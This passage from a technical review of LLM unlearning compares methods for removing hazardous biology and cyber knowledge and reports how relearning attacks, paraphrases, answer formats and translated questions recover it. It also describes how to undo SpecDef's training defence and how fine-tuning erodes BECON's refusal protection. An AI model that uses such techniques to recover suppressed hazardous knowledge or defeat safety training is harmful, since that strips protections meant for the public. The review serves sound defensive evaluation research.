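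The researchers tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) on five datasets: the two WMDP subjects, facts about famous people, answers that encourage cruelty to animals, and sycophantic answers. They also tested a fourth model, Gemma 4 E4B, on two of the datasets. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on WikiText had moved by a fixed amount, equivalent to an increase in error of about 0.4%. They then measured the probability each model gave to the tokens of the correct or harmful answer. Across the four models, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability after relearning was 8 to 50 times that of the best of five baselines on WMDP's biology questions, and 4 to 15 times on cruelty to animals.

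The table gives the probabilities for Llama on WMDP's biology questions.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Training on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Training on WikiText | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Training only in weak directions | – | – | 2.7% |

NPO kept most of its small effect here. It had lowered the probability by 2.3 points before the attack on other hazardous facts, and 2.0 points of that reduction remained afterwards. RepSelect's reduction shrank from 14.0 points to 13.0. In this case, RepSelect's main advantage is that it can unlearn far more before it exhausts the budget, though its changes also last slightly better.

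Answer probability also has no known baseline. The answers contain ordinary words as well as key terms, so even a model trained without these facts would give them some probability, but nobody knows how much. If it would give them 8%, a score of 2% would mean that the edited model avoids the answers. Training a reference model without the facts would provide the baseline.

When the researchers loosened the budget a hundredfold, RepSelect's probability after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, while every baseline stayed above 11%. More damage did bring more robustness, contrary to the 0.1% rule. But at the two loosest settings, MMLU accuracy dropped from 71% to 61% and then 49%.

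At the standard budget, MMLU scores hardly changed. Llama also continued passages of ordinary biology text almost as well as before, with its overlap with the real continuations falling from 31.3% to 30.8%. The overlap is only indirect evidence about the knowledge most at risk, because a model can continue a passage plausibly without knowing the facts behind it.

### Filtering the input side or the output side

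RepSelect's ablations come closest to separating recognition from output, since they filter activations alone, gradients alone, or both. They also vary whether the common directions come from the forget set or the retain set, and whether to divide by the strengths or their squares. These runs omit the adapter and adjust only the size of the update.

| Source of the common directions | Activations only | Gradients only | Both |
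|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Better than no filter | Identical to activations only | Better than no filter |
| Retain set | Better than no filter | Hardly any help | With squared strengths, better than either alone in 14 of 15 cases |

The identical results in the forget-set row follow from the algebra. The directions come from G itself, so each input direction v_i is tied to one output direction u_i. Dividing on either side shrinks the same number σ_i:

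$$\sigma_i \to \sigma_{\min} \ \text{(one side)}, \qquad \sigma_i \to \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_i} \ \text{(both sides)}$$

For the same reason, filtering both sides by the strengths is identical to filtering one side by the squared strengths, so these runs can't show which side matters.

The retain set's directions are not tied together in this way, and in the runs that used it, filtering the activations helped. Filtering the gradients alone did almost nothing, but adding the gradient filter to the activation filter nearly always helped. This fits the Paris example, in which the facts shared more of their activations than of their gradients, so there was more overlap for the activation filter to remove.

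With squared strengths, directions from the retain set worked better than those from the forget set for famous people, sycophancy and animal abuse in all three models. For example, the answer probability for famous people in Qwen after relearning was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set. On WMDP, the two sources differed by at most 0.8 points.

The researchers give this version a theoretical justification. With Σ_a and Σ_g for the covariances of the retain set's activations and gradients, the update that unlearns most for a given amount of damage is approximately

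$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

ROME already contains the input half of this formula. Its update multiplies the target's coefficient list by C⁻¹, where C describes the coefficient lists of the knowledge to keep. ROME edits values, so preferring to filter the recognition side does not imply preferring key edits.

Filtering more forget-set directions helped up to 128, but increasing the number to 1,024 made little further difference. When the researchers instead confined the update to a single band of directions of similar strength, the models generally unlearned more and recovered less with weaker bands. The exception was animal abuse in Qwen, where strong bands gave better results before the relearning attack but not after it.

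### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of Llama's MLP activations on the forget set. They measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement a relearning attack reversed. Unlearning mostly moved activations along the few strongest components, and the attack often reversed over 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the weak ones, which they call minor components.

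Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that an attacker reverses along component k after T steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. If an attack has reversed 99% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 4.5% along another with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula alone, an attacker who trained for long enough would still recover everything. Xiao and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen because minor components differ from fact to fact, so training on other facts doesn't consistently move the weights along them.

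They apply the same reasoning to CIR and find that its two filters multiply. For a change that links input direction i to output direction j, the share left after the attack is

$$e^{-\eta\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,T}$$

where α_i is the average squared size of the attacker's activations along i, and β_j that of the gradients along j. The change lasts if the attacker's text rarely activates its input direction, or if its output direction hardly matters for that text. Either would protect a blocked key just as well as an erased value.

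Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), filters the loss instead of the update. With MLP breaking, MCU removes the strongest components from a layer's current and original outputs before comparing them, so reducing the loss requires changing only the remaining components. MCU can be used alongside CIR. The table shows Llama's accuracy before and after held-out relearning, with MLP breaking as the loss throughout.

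| Dataset | Original model | CIR | CIR with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 57.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

After the relearning attack, accuracy on hazardous questions was three to nine points lower with MCU than without it, with little further loss on MMLU. Because the versions with and without MCU started from different accuracies, Xiao and colleagues also compared checkpoints that had forgotten equally well. After relearning, these checkpoints scored 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it on cyber questions, and 25.4% and 29.6% on biology questions.

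A control experiment supports the choice of the top directions. Removing 32 middle-ranking directions from the cyber outputs, instead of the top 32, gave 36.9% accuracy after the attack, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%. Both results are about the same as with CIR alone. The biology control used eight directions and gave the same ranking with smaller gaps.

The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The test set is a fifth of the questions, about 41 for cyber and 29 for biology. On biology, removing two directions instead of eight raised accuracy after the attack to 36.7%, which is worse than CIR alone, while removing four lowered it to 24.3%. Without CIR, MCU had little effect on WMDP. With MLP breaking, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 52.0% on cyber and from 58.8% to 57.5% on biology. On cyber, CIR did better with sharpness-aware minimisation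 (28.5%) than with MCU, but MCU was better on the other two datasets. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training technique that makes the result less sensitive to small weight changes.

### Directions, layers and matrices

Sondej and Yang's search for good settings is a rare comparison between choosing which directions to edit and choosing where in the model to edit. The table shows accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning, with no retain training and a damage limit of 0.5%.

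| Method | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Circuit Breakers with CIR | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Without the filter, the choice of layers made a difference of about two points, and accuracy after the attack was near its original level for every group of layers. Adding the filter helped in every group and made the choice of layers matter more. The best group, layers 6 to 12, is early enough to include some of the layers where other studies found fact lookup, although the last group did second best with MLP breaking.

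No such comparison exists for matrices. RepSelect filters the gate, up and down projections together, and its ablations vary the side of the update but not the matrix that receives it. The evidence for input weights comes mainly from MUDMAN, which masks individual weights and so leaves many common directions in the update. Training the down projection may have disrupted retained text because of those directions rather than because that matrix holds the values. If so, filtering them out would narrow the gap between the matrices.

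For now, the choice of directions has better support than the choice of matrix, because adding or removing the filter changes the outcome while the rest of the method stays the same. A direct test of the choice of matrix would keep the filter and the damage limit fixed and train only the gate, up or down projection in separate runs.

The main relearning tests of CIR, RepSelect and MCU all train the model on different facts from the ones they test, so they don't cover an attacker who has the removed facts. Training on those facts would activate exactly the rare directions that these methods edit, so the theory predicts much faster recovery.

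Scale could also be a problem. The forget sets cover a few hundred facts at most, but removing a whole field would require covering many thousands. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the more facts a forget set contains, the fewer directions can be specific to one fact.

The methods also assume that whatever is common in the forget set is harmless. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this assumption suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may rely on common representations. Some hazardous capabilities may rely on them too. If the danger comes from combining ordinary laboratory skills, much of it will lie in the directions these methods are designed to leave unchanged.

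## Rewording, answer formats and other languages

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't retrain it, but they can ask for the same fact in countless ways. Key edits and value edits should fail this test for different reasons. Let E be the set of neurons that an editor has changed. The content that a layer supplies on an input x is

$$\sum_{i \in E} m_i(x)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} m_i(x)\,v_i$$

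A key edit makes the first sum zero only on inputs similar to those the editor considered, so a new phrasing can bring the fact back. Erasing the values makes the first sum zero for every x, however the user words the question. Neither edit changes the second sum, which includes any copies of the fact in other neurons. If rewording the question brings the fact back after a complete value edit, it must come from a copy the editor missed, in this layer or elsewhere. After a key edit, it could also come from the edited neurons themselves.

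Value edits like ROME's are also vulnerable to rewording, because the editor calculates the correction for one coefficient list, m\*. On a different list m, the edited layer adds only a fraction of it:

$$s = \frac{m^{\top}C^{-1}m^*}{m^{*\top}C^{-1}m^*}$$

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised version of this similarity in LLaMA-2. Rephrasing the subject's name or shuffling its tokens generally reduced it from 1.0 to less than 0.4, and adding a long unrelated passage reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. An edit that makes the model place Slovenia in Antarctica can therefore fail when the user writes "Republic of Slovenia". The old content remains in the model, which still produces it when the correction is too weak. A stronger correction could also affect other subjects, because different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, can have similar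 coefficient lists.

### Four changes to a prompt

Robustness tests often group together four changes that affect different steps of recall. Attention only carries information forward, so changing the text after a name does not affect the lookup at that name.

| Change | Lookup at the subject's name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Changes if the name or the text before it changes | Stays the same |
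| Multiple choice instead of a free answer | Stays the same if the question does, but the options trigger lookups of their own | Becomes a letter |
| Examples before the question | Can change, because attention carries them forward | Stays the same, unless the examples set another format |
| Another language | Changes if the question is in the new language | Changes if the answer is in the new language |

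A tester can come closest to changing only the answer by keeping the question the same and then asking for the answer spelled out letter by letter or in another language.

No known study compares key edits and value edits under the same rewordings. Existing studies mostly test ordinary unlearning. A fair comparison would edit the input weights of certain neurons in one copy of a model and the output weights of the same neurons in another, match the two copies' performance on the original questions, and then test both on reworded versions.

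There is especially little evidence on the effect of examples in the prompt. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, text placed before the question revived old answers, but that text contained the answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) better separates content from format by putting the same answered questions into the preceding dialogue in two versions, one with lettered options and one with the answer written out.

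### Paraphrases and indirect questions

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked about 25 facts concerning the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Direct questions name the shuttle. Indirect questions ask for the same facts but describe the event instead, for example as "the disaster of January 1986". Reverse questions state the fact and ask which shuttle it concerns. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them revealed it. The table shows the share of facts that Llama 3.2 3B still revealed after unlearning. The first three columns are for unlearning on direct questions only, and the last is for a broader training set that included reverse questions.

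| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Reverse, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 0% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% |

RMU hid nearly every fact when the question named the shuttle, but few when it didn't. The noise that RMU adds apparently depended on the name itself, since every capitalised "Challenger" triggered it and the lowercase word "challenger" never did. Accuracy also fell from 44% to zero on harmless questions about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The theory predicts these failures for a key edit, although the published version of RMU changes only output weights.

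The reverse questions are weaker evidence that the facts survived, because the answer to all of them is the same topic. A model that had lost all 25 facts could still answer many of them correctly by associating shuttle disasters with Challenger.

Broader training helped every method except RMU. Peleg and colleagues also developed JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse. After unlearning four topics in turn with JensUn++, Llama revealed only 3% of the facts under the worst of the standard phrasings. Adding role-play and questions in French and Spanish, none of which had appeared in training, raised the share by at most two percentage points for any method compared. Training on enough phrasings can evidently protect against many others, but a refusal doesn't show that the stored content is gone.

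Studies of other material also find that forgetting depends on the questions used for unlearning. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made far fewer errors on separate questions about the forgotten claims than on the questions used for unlearning. More generally, the automated prompt search in *REBEL* by Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) recovered answers from models that had passed standard tests.

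### The same fact in another answer format

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on answer formats. Its benchmark, ORT, asks about 200 famous people in four formats. The multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions test the same facts as each other. The spelled-out questions test the same facts as the simple ones but require the answer one character at a time.

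The researchers unlearned each person with four existing methods. Gradient ascent and NPO trained on plain text about the person, while DPO and rejection tuning, which teaches the model to refuse, trained on questions and answers. The table shows the probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct answer. The last row shows their own method, ROCR.

| Method | Simple question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
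|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 23.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 37.5% |
| ROCR | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Rejection tuning cut the probability by 58% on simple questions, the format closest to its training data, but by only 6% on multiple choice. It also cut the probability by 48% on simple questions about people the model was supposed to remember. The model had apparently learned to refuse based more on a question's form than on the person it was about.

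Gradient ascent worked about equally well on the first two formats, but its effect shrank from a 42% reduction to a 15% reduction on spelled-out answers, even though the facts were the same. Ye and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress particular answer tokens and leave the underlying knowledge in place. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly changes the last few layers.

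Relative reductions exaggerate the weakness on multiple choice because they don't correct for guessing. On questions with four options, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer by 20%, which is 31% of the probability above guessing. That is still well below its 49% reduction on the matching fill-in-the-blank questions. On Mistral 7B, NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%, but it also reduced it by 72% for people whose information the model was supposed to keep.

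ROCR redirects one concept to another. It changes the output weights of a single early MLP layer, using a formula much like AlphaEdit's, so that "Stephen King" produces the internal vector for "Donald Trump". The later layers then retrieve facts about Trump. When asked for King's first published novel, the edited model answered *The Art of the Deal*. Like RMU, ROCR changes values, but the effect is to block recognition, so whatever the later layers store about King is unchanged. As with CAE, a question that describes King without naming him might avoid the edit.

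In the athlete experiments, editing the lookup layers also carried over to multiple-choice questions better than editing the extraction stage did. This makes sense if choosing a letter and writing out the answer both depend on the same earlier lookup.

How testers score multiple-choice questions can also affect the result of a relearning attack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares choosing the most probable letter with choosing the option whose text is most probable. Fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy under letter scoring, but recovery was weaker under text scoring. Some apparent relearning may therefore be the model recovering its ability to answer with a letter.

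### Questions and answers in other languages

Translation can change the question, the answer or both. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, test these changes separately. They taught small Aya, Qwen and Llama models facts about invented authors and other material in one language, then made the models unlearn part of it in the same language. They tested the result in 174 combinations of language and script. In the table, 100% means the correct answer is as unlikely as in a model that never learned the facts, and a higher figure means it is even less likely.

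| Method | Original language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% |

On average, most of the forgetting carried over to translated questions when the answer stayed in the original language. With RMU, over a third of the knowledge was accessible again when the answer was translated too. Figures for translated answers are less stable because the models had gained much less from the original training when both question and answer were in another language, so a small change in probability produces a large change in percentage. Forgetting was also much weaker in some languages than the averages suggest. In the worst language for each model, RMU left an average of 75% of the access intact.

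An experiment with Hindi isolates recognition particularly well because only the script of the questions changed, while the answers stayed in native Hindi script. After unlearning with questions in Latin letters, the probability of one correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in native script. Both SimNPO and RMU suppressed answers far more when the script matched the one used for unlearning. This is hard to reconcile with the good average transfer across translated questions, but it shows that an edit can depend on the spelling of a question even when its meaning stays the same.

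Some differences between paraphrases in this study did not result from unlearning. Answers were most accessible after unlearning when questions were reworded with modal verbs such as "can", but those questions had also been the easiest before it.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* examines where unlearning changes the model internally. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one of five languages, then used DPO to unlearn 1% of the authors. They compared the model's internal vectors for a question and its translation. In the early and middle layers, the two vectors were about as similar after unlearning as before. Their similarity changed only in the late layers.

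The models' behaviour also suggested that languages share a representation. A model taught in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English, so it could retrieve the fact but not express it in German. Another model, taught in Turkish, scored only 11% on English questions, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

The researchers read this as suppression late in the model. However, they took every vector from the last token of the prompt, and a change in lookup might not show there until attention carries the fact to that token. For Chinese questions, a second analysis found that the vectors from before and after unlearning already formed separate groups by layer 10. The evidence for late changes is good, but it doesn't rule out earlier ones.

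Editing an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B using chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Editing layer 30 left English accuracy at 86%. Editing layer 2 reduced German accuracy from 68% to zero without any German training, but also cut accuracy on German history and law from 58% to 1%. Both final scores are far below what guessing would score, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers in German. They propose editing one of the middle layers, where translations have the most similar internal vectors.

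The training language matters too. In one setting of *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a model that underwent unlearning in Arabic with NPO scored 0.596 on the questions to be kept in Arabic, but averaged only 0.030 in other languages.

Unlearning in every language a model knows removes knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning in one, but it also makes the model produce more gibberish. When Skow and colleagues unlearned in English alone, models that knew six languages still fully revealed the facts they were meant to forget in 55% of their answers. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%.

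## Results on biological and cyber knowledge

Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to recover removed knowledge instead of searching for a prompt that elicits it. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger introduced held-out relearning to measure how much knowledge this retraining recovers. Later tests on hazardous knowledge used different training data, learning rates and attack lengths, which explains some of their contradictory results.

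### What held-out relearning recovered

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They unlearned the facts using plain statements, then attacked and tested the model using multiple-choice questions, so the forgetting had to carry over to another format.

After retraining on four fifths of the facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the remaining fifth. This held for WMDP, for the years of historical events and for a version of MMLU divided into unrelated subject groups. If the original model scores 65%, 88% of that is 57%, which preserves about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. The RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released also regained most of its lost accuracy.

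The researchers tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six passes through the training facts, and kept the best of the 36 scores. This selection inflates the result somewhat. In a control run, a model that had never learned the invented birthdays reached 31.2% at best, six points above guessing, which suggests the size of the inflation. The recovery of pretrained facts was far larger than that.

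Even when the researchers strengthened RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, relearning restored most of the forgotten years.

### Invented facts are easier to remove

The results differed for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers then removed these facts well enough to keep the recovery rate below 35%. Since a model fine-tuned on the birthdays knows nearly all of them, this means an accuracy of about 35% at most, close to the control's 31%. With RMU, the recovery rate remained high.

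Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Gradient difference may simply have undone the recent fine-tuning, which isn't possible for a fact the model learned from many texts during pretraining. RMU leaves most of the stored information alone, which would explain why the birthdays it targeted came back.

Much of the evidence on where to edit comes from experiments with facts about invented authors, which researchers taught to a model by fine-tuning. A method that erases those facts may only hide virology knowledge learned in pretraining. But this warning rests on a single dataset, and a small change to it reversed the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and relearning recovered the removed information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, relearning no longer recovered it.

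They also used the birthdays to test their method on a model that hides each fact separately, which in theory should defeat the method. To build this model, they trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. The facts therefore had to remain in the early layers. The retain set consisted of other birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

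This version correctly recalled 35% of the hidden birthdays and 82% of those it was meant to keep. Relearning quickly raised recall of the hidden birthdays to 83%. The hiding had also reduced recall of the retained birthdays, so part of the block may have been common to all of them. The experiment is still encouraging for the test, because relearning recovered facts that the researchers had tried hard to hide one by one.

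### Relearning at several learning rates

A relearning attack can fail because its learning rate is wrong. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates each, measuring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They stopped each attack when accuracy passed 60% or after 510 training steps. The table shows some of their results. TAR is the earlier defence that rehearses the attack during unlearning, and the filtered model is the one O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without hazardous biology.

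| Model | Before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 62.4% after 50 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 63.1% after 46 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
| Filtered pretraining | 40.8% | – | 61.8% after 126 steps |
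| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |

TAR lasted 66 steps at the highest rate, though it appeared to work almost perfectly at the lowest. Each of the ten defences passed 60% at one or more rates. RMU in its published form changes only output weights, while most of the other methods let training choose among many weights, but this difference had no visible effect on the outcome.

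The original Llama also improved, from 48% to 61% in ten steps, so besides undoing unlearning, the attack must have taught the model either some of the content or how to answer in the test's format. Xiao and colleagues measured 64% for Llama 3.1 8B on a subset of these questions, so the format probably accounts for much of the rise.

The filtered model provides a rough version of the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing, which is how fast a model learns the material when there is little to recover. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the nine unlearned models needed between 23 and 70 steps to pass 60%. The filtered model was still at 48% after 510 steps, although it started with a higher score than any of them. This is what one would expect if the unlearned models still held the knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model is a different, weaker model and may learn more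 slowly for that reason.

The ten defences do not include CIR or RepSelect, which gave the best results in held-out relearning, so it is unknown whether those two methods would withstand an attack like this one.

### Making training slower

Some defences leave the knowledge alone and try to make the model hard to train. Rosati and colleagues built an extreme example called SpecDef. It splits a weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor such as 10,000 and inserts an extra matrix C that cancels the change:

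$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}, \qquad C\,W' = U\Sigma V^{\top} = W$$

The researchers applied SpecDef to five layers of an unlearned Llama model. The model's answers stayed the same, but its loss curved so sharply that ordinary training steps destabilized it. Every relearning run, at all five learning rates, broke the model within about ten steps, and the biology score stayed below 20%.

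The last equation also contains the weakness. Multiplying C and W′ gives back the original matrix, and with it the original ease of training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a broader limit. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by using about k times as many layers. With k = 4, a value of 10,000 becomes 10. An attacker with enough skill can therefore restore fast training at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. SpecDef changes neither what the keys recognise nor what the values supply, so all the suppressed knowledge is then available again.

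Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine sharp curvature with small gradients in a method called BECON. During unlearning, it imagines one training step of fixed length ρ in the attacker's favour and penalises the improvement that this step would bring. For a small step, the penalty is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}\rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}\rVert$$

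where L is the error on the hazardous material. Minimising it leaves the attacker on a plateau with little slope in any direction. A switched-off neuron has the same effect on its own weights, but BECON doesn't specify which weights should produce the plateau.

The researchers added BECON to NPO and unlearned WMDP's biology material in Zephyr 7B. Before the relearning attack, accuracy was about 26%. Three passes of relearning raised it to 51% with NPO alone and left it at 26% with BECON. In a second test with 60 training samples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

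These are large differences, but the attack was small. The table compares it with three others.

| Test | Learning rates | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | six | six passes over 628 questions |
| Rosati and colleagues | up to five | 510 steps |
| Nguyen and colleagues | one | three passes, or 60 samples |
| O'Brien and colleagues | one | about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |

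Nguyen and colleagues updated the weights after every four samples, so each pass over the 60 samples made 15 updates. In tests by Rosati's team at the same learning rate, TAR took 66 steps to pass 60%. The attack was evidently strong enough to break NPO, so BECON adds resistance, but the attack can't show how long that resistance lasts.

The same researchers' tests on harmful requests suggest that BECON's protection wears off. They took a Llama 2 model trained to refuse such requests, immunised it with BECON and fine-tuned it on harmful answers. The model gave harmful replies to 1% of test requests after five passes, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the share from 1% to 34%. The WMDP test used the lower rate. These figures don't carry over directly to hazardous knowledge, because willingness to answer is easier to change than knowledge.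 Still, the researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

### Damage to ordinary biology and computing

After unlearning, a model can keep its general abilities but lose harmless knowledge of the subject it was made to unlearn. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, check for this by comparing three kinds of text: the material to be forgotten, material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia.

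Applying RMU to Llama 3.1 8B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, about 10,000-fold on the hazardous material and about 100-fold on the neighbouring material. Perplexity on Wikipedia didn't change, which means a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage. The figures combine biology and cyber, so they don't show which field was affected more.

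Ataee and Triantafillou also measure how sensitive each weight is to a kind of text, using the average of its squared gradient:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where N is the number of texts. RMU changed these sensitivities by 7.1% on the hazardous material, 6.0% on the neighbouring material and 0.2% on general text. The researchers classify it as partly localised, since the first figure is the largest. The uncertainty on the second is 1.2 points either way, though, so RMU may have changed both about equally.

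Like the causal score used to evaluate MANSU, this measure can't establish erasure, because a key edit that switches a neuron off also makes its value weights appear irrelevant. More generally, the researchers note that a large shift is evidence that the model has changed but doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Redirecting the residual stream can have stranger side effects, such as making a model more truthful. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. On Zephyr, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with the truthfulness direction and to 25.6% with a random one. The truthfulness direction also raised the model's score on a standard truthfulness test by about six points when it had to choose the one correct answer.

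The sentiment direction did more harm than a random direction. WMDP accuracy dropped to 26.5% and MMLU fell by less than four points, but the model correctly classified only 44% of negative film reviews, down from 83%. With a random direction, it still classified 77% correctly. This loss can't be detected from WMDP or MMLU scores. That such different directions all suppress hazardous answers also supports the view that RMU works by overwhelming the residual stream, regardless of the direction used.

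### Facts in biology and skills in programming

The case for erasing stored values depends on knowledge coming in separable pieces. For example, a model can forget which research group built a certain laboratory system and keep the rest of microbiology. But working out what a short program does is a skill that students, developers fixing bugs and people looking for weaknesses to exploit all use.

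WMDP contains questions that test knowledge and questions that test skills. To prepare it for held-out relearning, Deeb and Roger removed skill questions by searching for phrases such as "What is the output", then removed questions that were too similar to each other. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. The filter was deliberately aggressive and most of the discarded questions were false alarms, so skill questions and near-duplicates make up less of the benchmark than the three quarters removed.

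The researchers removed the skill questions because practice on one programming task improves performance on another, even in a model that never had the skill, so recovery on held-out tasks would not show what the weights contained beforehand. They say their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. The evidence on erasing cyber knowledge therefore concerns isolated facts, such as what a given tool does, and reveals little about the ability to attack a system.

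Both kinds of edit have trouble removing a skill because of the same kind of overlap that made forgetting Paris affect Madrid. A harmful and a harmless programming task may use the same skill in almost the same way, with hardly any direction that only one of them uses. Erasing the values that carry the skill would remove it from both tasks. A key edit could in principle treat the tasks differently, but only if their inputs differ, and a user can make a harmful request look harmless by leaving out the name of a hacking tool or presenting the task as routine maintenance.

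Specialist biology offers better targets for a value edit, at least where WMDP tests facts. The relearning results after CIR support this, since accuracy was closer to chance on biology than on cyber, though some of the cyber questions are easy to guess. But facts are only part of the danger in biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's biology questions don't directly measure a model's capabilities for misuse, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. Removing every fact in the benchmark could leave the model just as good at diagnosing a failed experiment.

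Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish untraining, which removes the influence of particular texts, from unlearning, which removes a broader concept or behaviour. They count WMDP as unlearning because it targets hazardous abilities. But most of the methods that have lowered WMDP scores work from a fixed collection of texts or questions, and we can't tell from their success on those how much of the broader ability has been removed.

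### A gate outside the weights

A company that serves a model from its own computers can skip the editing and intervene while the model runs. GUARD-IT, which Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, describe, needs no training:

1. A small separate model, which places texts on similar topics close together, sorts the forget set into clusters.
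2. For each cluster, GUARD-IT records the average residual stream at an early layer of the main model.
3. When a user sends a question, the small model compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the main model answers as usual.
4. If at least one is, GUARD-IT averages the recorded streams of the matching clusters and removes the part they share with harmless text. It then turns the current stream away from the resulting direction.

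With h for the stream, v for that direction and α for the strength, the last step is

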